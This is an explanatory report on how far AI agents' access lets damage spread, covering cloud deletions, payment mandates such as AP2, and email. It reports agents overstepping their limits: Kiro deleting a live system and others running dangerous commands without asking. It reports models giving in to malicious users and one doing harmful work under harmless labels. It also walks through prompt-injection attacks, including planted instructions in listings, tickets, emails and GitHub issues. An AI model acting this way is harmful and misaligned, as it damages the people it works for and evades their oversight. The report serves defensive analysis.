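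The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon also claimed AI was involved only by "coincidence" and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon is right that people can cause such problems too. In 2017 a typing error brought down much of AWS's data centre in northern Virginia, according to King (2017) in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*. But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without human intervention.

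The same dispute arose again in March 2026, over outages in Amazon's retail business. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but no longer did by the time of the meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

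Both explanations of the December outage can be true. Kiro chose a drastic fix, and the role allowed it, so a more cautious choice or a narrower role would have prevented the outage. Companies can correct a role more easily than an agent's judgment, which is a good reason to start with the role, but the agent's choice also mattered. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

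Public reports suggest that deletions like PocketOS's are a common kind of accident. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. According to RIAMO's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved real damage, 65 times through deleted data. The agents nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running dangerous commands. These figures can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells products that control what agents can access.

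### When one agent approves another's access

Amazon's remedy was peer review, but The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer. If another agent could do the reviewing, that agent's authority would matter too, even if it couldn't change production itself. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses the term "gatekeeping" for this kind of authority, where an agent that cannot read some data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Parisel also describes "composition", where an agent's reach depends partly on what other agents will do at its prompting. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss both. Even for a single identity, it is generally hard to decide whether someone could gain a given right through permitted steps unless the system restricts those steps, a result Parisel credits to Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976).

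Parisel's measure places everything a company owns in a tree. The company is at the top, at depth 0, and below it come divisions, departments, teams and finally single resources, such as a database or a queue of requests. For two actions a and b on different resources, he defines the blast radius as

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that is higher when either resource is sensitive. If both resources belong to one team, D is 3 and the second factor is 1/128. It rises to 1/32 for two teams in one department, 1/8 for two departments in one division, and 1/2 for two divisions. Two actions on the same resource have a radius of zero. Parisel's radius therefore measures how far apart in the company an agent's permissions lie, whereas exposure measures how much the company could lose.

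In the model, one agent influences another if the span between their permissions reaches a threshold θ and the first can either write to something the second reads or exchange messages with it. For a shared resource, the span is the largest radius between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. The company also sets a budget τ, which caps the radius of any agent's effective autonomy. In Parisel's illustration, θ is 0.21875 and τ is 0.5.

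In an invented example, three agents work at a company whose Engineering and Finance departments belong to one division. A help-desk agent reads support tickets owned by one Engineering team and writes access requests owned by another. An approver reads those requests, checks them against Finance's staff list, and writes its approvals in Engineering. An analyst reads the approvals and Finance's payment records. F is 1 for the tickets, 1.5 for the requests and approvals, and 1.75 for anything in Finance.

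| Agent | Radius of its own permissions | Radius including agents it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk agent | 1.5 × 1/32 = 0.047 | 0.219 |
| Approver | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Analyst | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.219 | 0.219 |

The help-desk agent writes requests in Engineering, and the approver reads a staff list in Finance, so the span between them is 1.75 × 1/8, which just reaches θ. The span from the approver's approvals to the analyst's payment records is the same. The help-desk agent's effective autonomy therefore includes reading payment records, although it has no permission to read them and shares nothing with the analyst. An outsider might exploit this by hiding an instruction in a support ticket. The help-desk agent would file a request, the approver would accept it, and the analyst would open the records.

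All three agents are well within the budget of 0.5. A separate check catches the problem, using the company's list of the resources that each approval unlocks. Parisel's test reports "collusion" if an agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it, or the other way round. The approver influences the analyst here, so the test flags them, regardless of what either agent intends. The test also reports agents whose combined reach crosses between areas the company wants kept apart.

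The budget could not have flagged this chain. Parisel proves that his distance is an ultrametric, meaning the distance from x to z never exceeds the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. Because agents connected through a queue share that queue, a chain of them never spans more than its widest member does alone. If every agent meets the budget by itself, a chain that connects only through shared resources meets it too. This limit does not apply to direct messages. If a help-desk agent with permissions only in another division could message the analyst, its radius would rise to 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875, well over the budget.

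The warning also depends on θ, which the company chooses. Setting it at 0.22 would remove both links in the example, and the collusion warning with them. The model ignores time, so it can't represent an approval that expires. It also doesn't distinguish reading from deleting. PocketOS's database and the backups in the same volume would count as one resource, and an agent that could only erase that volume would have a radius of zero. Parisel tried the method only on an invented company and leaves measuring its precision to future work. The method seems most useful for finding approval chains that nobody meant to create.

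### One project, one organisation, one provider

How far the damage could spread depends first on what the credential covers. A token for one project exposes that project, an administrator's role exposes the whole organisation, and some credentials inside a cloud provider could expose all of its customers. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) quotes California's Frontier AI Models Act, SB 53, which sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

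Damage to a single project will rarely approach that threshold. PocketOS's database was vital to the company and to the firms that relied on it, but a good backup was enough to restore it. The exception is a project whose code many others install, because a harmful change there spreads to them through updates.

Harm to a single organisation could cross the financial threshold if the organisation was large and permanently lost its data. An agent would have to delete the backups as well as the live systems, with no enforced delay on deletion and no copy out of its reach. The harm could cross the threshold for deaths only if people's safety depended on the organisation and it could not work by hand while its systems were down.

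Cloud providers reach much further, as two recent outages show. In October 2025 an AWS failure disrupted services including Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025). It lasted 15 hours, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to an article on ThreatCluster. On 12 and 13 November 2026 a technical fault disrupted Microsoft 365 for about 24 hours. Microsoft said the fault had nothing to do with an AI agent. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that Brazil's judicial council suspended court deadlines across the country, while England's NHS Supply Chain had delays with incoming orders but kept its warehouses and transport running.

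Providers also depend on one another. The Railway customer support thread *Service crashed post-incident, container stuck at "Mounting volume", no backups* (2026) links to Railway's report on a May outage of its Google Cloud account. Railway's customers were therefore exposed to a failure at a company they may never have dealt with.

In these outages, customers lost access for a day or so, but most of their data survived. An agent that erased the data would do far more harm, and for a large provider a billion dollars would be a low estimate. The agent would need one credential, or a chain of grants, that reached many customers at once. The deletion would have to take effect in many regions before staff noticed and include the backups, which many customers keep with the same provider. The number of deaths would depend on what services the customers provided and whether they had a fallback.

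Providers build their systems to prevent this. Kiro was working inside a provider, on a service that customers used, and the interruption still affected only one service in one of 39 regions. None of the published accounts describes an agent whose credential covered a provider's whole customer base. An accident is also unlikely to meet all the conditions, since a mistaken deletion doesn't usually remove the backups as well. A deliberate attack might remove them, whether the intent came from a person or from a misaligned agent.

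Many organisations can also be exposed together without sharing a credential. Thousands of companies may give the same agent product access to their own accounts, and a fault in the product, or a malicious instruction in a code library they all use, could affect them all at once. The total exposure could be very large even if each company's is modest.

### Would an agent refuse?

If a catastrophe on this scale probably needs intent, it matters whether an agent would help a user who meant harm. Song and Qi, of the University of Virginia, tested this with command-line agents, which run commands on a computer as a programmer would. They searched 5,770 US court opinions for crimes in which a computer would have been useful and turned these into 836 tasks, of which they used 300 for single requests and 30 for longer conversations. A second AI system played the malicious user and, in the conversations,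 kept going when the agent refused.

They tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, GLM-4.5, MiMo-v2-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. When they simply gave the models the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every one, GPT-5.2 refused 62% and Gemini-3-Flash refused 5%. Under persistent pressure, all eight gave in on every task. The simulated user needed an average of about 20 turns to persuade Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with four or five for the five open models.

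Song and Qi then scored how bad the results were. Their score is

(1 − r) × (h + c) / 2,

where r is the share of tasks refused, h (from 0 to 100) is how much the agent helped, and c (also from 0 to 100) is the scale of harm its work could enable. In the long conversations the eight models scored between 65.3 and 82.8, with MiMo-v2-Flash highest and Claude Haiku 4.5 just behind at 82.1.

A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, did all the judging, and it is related to one of the models tested. It wrongly marked two of GPT-5.2's runs as refusals. When Song and Qi read them, they found that GPT-5.2 had done the harmful work under harmless labels. The scores are also hard to interpret. The judge's instructions reserve 100 for hundreds of millions of dollars in losses or thousands of deaths, but Song and Qi describe scores of 40 to 55 as misuse with projected losses of hundreds of millions to billions.

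The harm was simulated. The agents could write files, but a language model made up the replies from the email, database and cloud tools, and the judge had instructions to assume that whatever the agent built was deployed successfully and kept running. A fraud scheme could therefore score highly without getting past a bank's checks, finding a victim or surviving a police complaint. The scores are weak evidence of how much damage the agents would do in the world. The refusal rates are better evidence, because the agents did agree to the tasks. These rates suggest that a company can't rely on refusals to contain a determined user who has broad access.

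One part of the study comes close to testing access directly. Song and Qi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 what looked like a real workplace, with project settings, office documents and internal company systems such as databases and file servers. Its score for the scale of harm rose from 65.7 to 83.7, while its score for how much it helped fell from 98.6 to 88.2. The extra systems or the realistic documents might equally explain the higher harm score, because all of these changed together. Isolating the effect of access would require running the same agent on the same tasks twice, changing only its permissions.

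## Authority to pay and trade

A payment moves money to someone else, who may return it or disappear with it, whereas a deleted database can be restored only if someone has a copy. The amount an agent can lose therefore depends on how it holds money as well as how much it can access.

### Five ways to give an agent money

The table gives the usual position for each kind of access. Details vary by bank and country.

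| What the agent holds | Who can stop further payments | Getting back money already sent |
|---|---|---|
| A stored card | The cardholder or the bank that issued it, by freezing the card, often within minutes | The bank can dispute the charge with the merchant, which takes weeks or months |
| A virtual card with limits | The issuer, which automatically refuses anything over the limit | As for a stored card |
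| A bank or treasury login | The bank or the company's administrator, as soon as one of them notices | A wire is normally final on arrival, and an instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds. After that the sender depends on the recipient's bank, or on the recipient |
| A crypto wallet key | Nobody can cancel the key, but the owner can move what is left to a new wallet | Nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer, though issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them |
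| A trading account | The broker, by cutting off access, within seconds if the check is automatic | An exchange cancels only clearly erroneous trades. Otherwise the owner must trade back at whatever the price now is |

The amount at risk also depends on the type of access. A stored card exposes its credit limit, and a wallet key exposes the wallet's whole balance. A treasury login may reach every account the employee can use. A trading account that can borrow may lose more than its owner put in.

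The best-known losses by agents holding funds involve crypto wallets. Freysa, an agent built as a public game in November 2024, had instructions never to give away its prize pool, and players paid to send it messages trying to get it to do so. After 481 failed attempts, a player sent a message claiming that its transfer function was for receiving money, and the agent sent him the whole pool, about $47,000. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an agent that posted about crypto markets, and queued two messages that made it send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The first attack manipulated the model and the second went through the software around it, but each loss took a single transfer that nobody could reverse.

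### Why a cap on each payment fails

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that pay invoices. Each may pay up to €2,000 at a time, 30 times an hour, with no daily total. A fault or a fraud sets them all paying the wrong people, and someone notices after three hours. The exposure is

20 × €2,000 × 30 × 3 = €3.6 million.

A daily limit of €5,000 per agent would cut this to €100,000, and a daily limit of €25,000 shared by all the agents would cut it to €25,000. The table shows what happens if the company notices later or runs more agents.

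| Limits in force | 20 agents, 3 hours | 20 agents, 6 hours | 40 agents, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 per payment, 30 payments an hour | €3.6 million | €7.2 million | €7.2 million |
| The same, plus €5,000 a day per agent | €100,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| The same, plus €25,000 a day shared | €25,000 | €25,000 | €25,000 |

In the formula loss = min(V, r × T), a cap on each payment affects only r, the rate of loss, so the loss keeps growing until someone steps in. Without a limit on the number of payments, the cap barely affects r, because an agent that can't pay €10,000 at once can make five payments of €2,000. A cap on total payments sets V, the most that can be lost. The 20 agents can pay out €20,000 a minute between them, so they would reach their shared cap in 75 seconds. After that, the loss would be the same whether someone noticed in three hours or six.

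This holds only if the ceiling works as intended. If it resets at midnight and the three hours run from 22:30 to 01:30, the company can lose €50,000. If 20 agents ask to pay €2,000 each at once, and the software compares each request with the day's total before it has recorded the others, all 20 pass and €40,000 goes out. To prevent this, the software has to reserve each amount before it releases the money. A ceiling on card payments also doesn't limit the same agents' bank transfers.

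If an agent has a separate budget for each payee, every new payee raises the total it can spend, even though nobody has approved a higher total. Dakota, a company whose software lets agents pay within signed limits, gives this reason in its documentation for refusing to add a payee unless the spending rule also has an overall ceiling.

Under a shared ceiling, one faulty agent can use up the day's allowance in about 25 minutes and leave the other 19 unable to pay anyone. A company whose genuine invoices come to €300,000 a day would need a ceiling much higher than €25,000. Restricting payments to suppliers it already knows would then protect it more than the ceiling does, since money sent to a real supplier by mistake is easier to recover than money sent to a thief.

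### What AP2's signatures prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let agents buy things while keeping a clear record of what the buyer approved. These records, called "mandates", are digitally signed. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the text. The first version, from 2025, had an intent mandate for what the user wanted, a cart mandate for the goods and price, and a payment mandate. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Each can be "open", setting limits in advance, or "closed", covering one purchase. The open mandates replace the intent mandate.

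When the user won't be there to approve the final purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. In the example given in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limit is $200, payable to one named merchant within an hour. The mandate also names the agent's own key, so another agent can't use it. This proves which limits the user accepted.
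2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs the final checkout. This proves what the merchant offered and at what price.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout, so neither works for a different cart. In the example, the agent signs for $199, 13 seconds after the open mandate was created.
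4. The user's wallet provider checks the payment mandate against the limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.
5. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which the parties can produce in a dispute.

If the user is present, she sees and approves the finished cart herself. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds".

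None of these signatures shows that the agent chose well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early study of attacks on AP2, found that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what is bought but does not constrain how the agent decides to buy it. Google's *Security and Privacy Considerations* for AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Protection therefore has to come from the limits in the open mandates.

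AP2 offers both kinds of limit used in the arithmetic above. An "amount range" caps each payment, and a "budget" caps the total an agent may spend by reusing one mandate. But each open mandate is tied to one agent's key, so 20 agents with 20 mandates have 20 budgets, which gives the company the €100,000 result. A shared ceiling would have to come from the company's wallet provider or bank.

A budget also works only if the party checking it keeps a running total. The payment-checking gateway from FARIGATE, a small vendor, records AP2 budgets but does not yet enforce them, according to its documentation. Developers could also confuse the units, because AP2's specification defines the amount range in cents, but its example of a budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. A developer who wrote a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, could authorise $100,000 if the budget is read in dollars.

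Even an enforced limit may not be the one the user wanted. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond the Mandate* with their own test system, since they found no complete public deployment of AP2. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that such a purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies the range into the open mandate. The user sees the $80 ceiling, described as headroom for the checkout, and approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

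This attack works only if several things go wrong at once. Part of the agent should have questioned the higher limit, and it fails to do so only because an earlier update loosened its instructions. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and reject anything above the user's stated limit.

### Tests that changed the choice and left the payment intact

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran attacks on Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2, using fictional users and cards. The attacker was a merchant who controlled only the text of its product listings.

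One attack used that text to tell the agent to look up another customer's payment methods, and it worked in 90% of 50 trials. It leaked a description of the victim's card, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", rather than a usable number. The cause resembles the confused deputy problem, because the wallet service returned payment methods for whatever email address the agent supplied. No mandate could have prevented the leak, because the lookup happens before there is a cart to sign for.

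In another attack, the listing contained instructions for the agent to add items, change prices or pay a different recipient. The resulting carts passed AP2's checks in 56% of 50 trials, although they no longer matched what the merchant had displayed.

The attack that was hardest to stop contained no instructions. The merchant stated, for example, that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. An agent running on a newer Google model chose the more expensive product in 73% of 90 trials. The cart was accurate, since it listed a product on display at its displayed price.

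The false claim worked 23% to 73% of the time on 17 Google models, 41% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant or suggest a third product. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but when it read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product all 12 times.

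These rates are closer to a worst case than an average. Louck and colleagues refined the wording of the two instruction-based attacks over three rounds, raising the lookup attack's rate from 32% to 60% to 90%, and they were also promoting their own defence. But a real fraudster would refine the wording too.

Results from 27 models show which manipulated purchases AP2's limits would have stopped. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments to the wrong recipient. A ceiling at the displayed price of $349 rejected all 534 attempts to charge $401.35, but it allowed all 597 purchases with an unrequested extra because the extra did not change the total. A tight ceiling rejected all 567 purchases of a more expensive product, but a generous budget for the whole category would have allowed them. The limits are empty in Google's sample agent for purchases that a person confirms.

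Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest match. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts they tried it on. It also interrupted 16 of 24 honest purchases where the more expensive product was the right one, and in all 16 the user had stated no budget. Shoppers who see such prompts often may start approving them without reading them.

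In these tests, a single shopper loses the difference between two prices. That is far less than the wallet losses above because the payment limits restrict what the agent can spend. An agent that can only buy a $349 product from an approved merchant can lose little money, however badly it reasons.

### Where banks, card networks and shops stood in late 2026

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for AI agents that shop. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their warning that when things go wrong there is "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". According to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, the banks worry about agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, or that steer shoppers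 towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want agents to identify themselves in transactions, and they want more openness about how agents make decisions and safeguards for customer data. Neither report mentions a proposal for a compulsory spending ceiling.

Banks have their own reasons to be cautious about agents that can pay, because they handle the disputes when a purchase goes wrong and would lose business if agents steered customers away from cards. Shoppers also report being cautious. In PYMNTS research, half of the Americans surveyed had bought something with the help of AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay.

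Card networks have mostly tried to make agents identifiable and narrow their authority. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that replace the card number with a token issued for a particular agent, which works only within limits the cardholder sets. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also records what the cardholder authorised. Louck and colleagues point out that this record helps to settle disputes but does not prevent them.

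Some retailers want to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on its site. In the autumn of 2026 it blocked Meta's Muse shopping assistant and asked Meta to exclude Amazon from the assistant's purchases. Centrum.cz's *Když AI nakoupí špatně, kdo vrátí peníze?*, a Czech news report, says Amazon objected partly because the assistant did not identify itself clearly enough. Blocking protects customers from an agent nobody can trace, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to exclude rivals, because it sells through its own assistant. Agents are also bringing shops more visitors. The British retailer John Lewis said in September that they accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

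ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to set firm spending limits, approve each purchase where the service allows it, and pay by credit card. It also suggests keeping a copy of the instructions given to the agent, because it could decide a dispute.

### Who pays when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

Payment law was written for cases in which a person either approved a payment or did not. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of a consumer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. The purchase was within her budget, the agent paid with her card, and the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

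In the United States, the answer depends first on how she paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It does not usually treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether an AI agent counts as "someone" is unsettled, but if it does, she probably bears the loss. Credit cards offer more protection against theft, and a cardholder can also dispute goods that never arrived or were not as described. Neither protection helps much if the shop sent the shoes that were ordered. Her best remedy may be the shop's returns policy or, if the agent's provider promised to cover mistakes, the provider's contract.

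Regulation E covers only consumers, so companies have less protection, and their contracts with the bank and the agent's supplier largely determine who pays. Mondaq's commentary recommends asking in advance who can suspend a compromised agent's credentials, and how quickly. The answers affect both the size of the loss and who is blamed for it.

A standing permission to spend can cause a loss and also hide the reason for it. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one. The shop sees a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for any purchase. It doesn't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's provider. A token issued only for this task would have let the agent search but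 not check out.

AP2's open mandates would narrow this gap because they carry the user's limits to the merchant and the wallet provider. They would not settle the running-shoes case, in which the agent stayed within every limit. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct the US standards agency to work on ways to verify what authority a user gave an agent. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the user's request to the final purchase across all the companies involved.

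AP2 may also be slow to cut off an agent that has gone wrong. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival design from a banking standards body, claims that AP2 has no way to revoke a running agent's authority, so a compromised agent continues "until someone notices". This criticism uses the terms of AP2's first version. In version 0.2, mandates can expire, and the specification recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish. Even with a one-hour expiry, a compromised agent would have ample time to make a payment.

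### Compulsory ceilings in the stock market

Payment agents are new, but the US stock market already has a rule for automated systems that can spend faster than people can react. Brokers used to let some customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, sometimes without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this unchecked access in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's controls must reject it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch duplicate orders and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. The broker must manage these controls directly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

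Knight Capital shows both why the rule exists and how it can fail. On 1 August 2012 the firm installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending orders without stopping. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the rule. According to the SEC, the account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any automatic control. A payment gateway can likewise record a budget without enforcing it.

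A similar rule for payment agents would require the bank or wallet provider, rather than the agent's owner, to enforce a cap on the agent's total spending. This would protect owners who never think to set one. It would also put the check outside the agent's control, so a manipulated agent could not override it.

The comparison has limits. The Market Access Rule protects brokers and markets from a customer's orders, so a customer can still lose everything in the account if their agent trades badly below the threshold. The rule already covers agents that trade shares through a US broker, but not card payments, bank transfers or private crypto wallets. Compulsory ceilings would also be hard to set, since a sensible total for a corner shop would be too low for a wholesaler to operate.

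### Whether the harm could spread beyond the owner

A single company's payment agents are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. At €1.2 million an hour, the 20 agents above would take nearly five weeks without interruption to lose €1 billion, and their owner would probably run out of money first. Theft also moves wealth rather than destroying it. Wider damage would require many agents to go wrong at the same time, or one agent to gain access to the systems that banks use to pay each other.

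Many agents could go wrong together because they share a supplier or a weakness. If one agent product paid invoices for 10,000 companies, each exposed to €100,000, a single fault could cost €1 billion. Mondaq's commentary warns that platforms which gather payment credentials from many customers may become "a new kind of common point of compromise". Louck and colleagues found that a single false sentence about stock led models from several companies to pick the more expensive of two products. If that weakness affected a million shoppers, it would cause a million small overcharges.

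A stock market crash in 2010 is a closer precedent for correlated harm. On 6 May an automated program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion without regard to price or time. US regulators found that other automated traders then passed the contracts rapidly among themselves as prices fell. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Economists still dispute how much the selling program contributed to the crash. The event suggests that if enough trading agents reacted to the same signal in the same way, they could harm people who never used one. A limit on how much each agent can trade would not necessarily prevent this.

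The best evidence on payment systems between banks comes from thefts by humans. In February 2016, attackers using Bangladesh Bank's credentials sent 35 payment instructions, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. Five, worth $101 million, went through before banks stopped the rest. Most of the $81 million that reached the Philippines was never recovered. An agent with the same credentials would have had the same authority and could have sent the instructions faster.

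That is a reason for caution about such credentials, but it reveals little about how likely an agent is to misuse them. The agent losses described above are roughly 10,000 times smaller than a billion dollars, and the tests of AP2 used shopping agents with fictional cards. These losses and tests are almost no evidence about agents with access to a bank's treasury or a settlement system, where the exposure would be greatest.

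## Email, messaging and other channels to people

An agent with no access to a company's bank account can still write to someone who has it. A message by itself moves no money and deletes no data, but the person who receives it may do either in response. Access to a mailbox can also let an agent into other accounts.

### A mailbox as a credential

Most online services let a customer who has forgotten her password reset it through a link emailed to the address on file. Whoever opens the link can choose the new password, so an agent that can read her mailbox and use a web browser can take over any account that resets this way. If it can also delete mail, it can remove the evidence before she sees it. Its effective authority includes all these accounts, though she never gave it their passwords and probably couldn't list them.

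An outsider can use the same route. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", imagines one in an email that tells his assistant to forward his password resets to the sender and then delete them from his inbox. The sender would ask a service to reset Willison's password, wait for the assistant to forward the link, and log in.

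The owner can limit the damage by protecting important accounts with a code from a phone app or a physical key, since neither passes through the mailbox. She can also send password resets to a second address that the agent can't read. Companies whose staff use one central login are less exposed, because fewer of their accounts reset by email.

### Writing in someone else's name

In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as an executive, a supplier or a lawyer and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025 and losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $15,000 for credit card and cheque fraud, so a trusted email address can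 be worth much more to an impostor than a stolen card.

The total includes losses to criminals who only imitated an email address and never broke into a mailbox. In one case, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 to a thief after receiving an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The total leaves out victims who never complained. It is also weak evidence about AI, since victims linked only $30 million of the losses, about 1%, to AI, and many may not have known whether the criminal used it.

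An agent that writes from its user's own mailbox can be more convincing than most of these criminals. Its messages come from her real account, so they pass mail systems' checks for forged senders, and they can continue a conversation she started. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. A clerk who receives a payment request from her manager's account can't tell from the message whether the manager wrote it, approved it or even saw it. A request from an agent's own clearly labelled address would carry less of the manager's authority.

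The clerk also has permissions that the agent lacks. Suppose a company lets an agent read invoices but not pay them. The agent can ask the accounts department to pay one, and if the clerk agrees, the money goes out just as if the agent had permission to pay. Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority in terms of credentials and tool servers, so their measure would not include this route. Including people would make it much harder to calculate, because a clerk may refuse. Stix and colleagues similarly warn that a capable agent might persuade people to widen its access.

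### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions where the agent will read them and get it to send out the private data.

In an attack that researchers reported in 2025 on users of GitHub's tool server, the attacker opens an issue in a public repository and writes an instruction into it. The repository's owner asks her agent to go through the open issues. The agent reads the planted instruction along with the genuine bug reports, follows it, and opens the owner's private repositories, which her token also covers. It then copies what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where the attacker can read it.

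GitHub's permission checks would have allowed every step, since the owner may read her own private repositories and open pull requests. The harm came from combining the steps, and one tool server provided the tools for all of them.

Removing any one property would have stopped the attack, but each removal has a drawback. The agent could ignore strangers' issues, but reading their bug reports is much of the work of running a public project. A token limited to the one repository would have kept the private code out of reach, but only until a later task needed broader access. A read-only token would have blocked the pull request, but the agent might have had another way to send data out. If it can load web pages, it can include the stolen text in a URL it requests from the attacker's server. Willison notes that loading an image, or showing the user a link to click, can be enough.

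Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes don't protect a user who connects an email tool from one supplier to a web tool from another, because neither supplier controls the combination.

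An email assistant can have the whole trifecta through a single login, since the inbox holds private data, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied four popular agents that people run on their own computers and connect to email, calendars and other accounts. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same context. Their setup files usually include warnings about prompt injection, but the language model processes them as ordinary text, so a later message can override them.

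Some companies sell filters that detect planted instructions. Willison distrusts them, because even a claim to catch 95% of attacks is a poor result in security. An attacker can send as many emails as he likes. If each has a 5% chance of getting through, 20 emails give him a 64% chance of at least one success. (This assumes that the attempts are independent. A filter that blocked the sender after the first attempt would do better, and one that always missed the same wording would do worse.)

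### Meta's Rule of Two and its price

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

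An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised, and at a minimum a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes as well as messages, so the rule still applies when a planted email makes an agent delete files without leaking anything.

Meta works through the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The table adds what each arrangement costs and what could still go wrong.

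| Property the assistant gives up | Meta's arrangement | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It can't deal with new customers or anyone else unknown | A criminal may control a trusted sender's mailbox |
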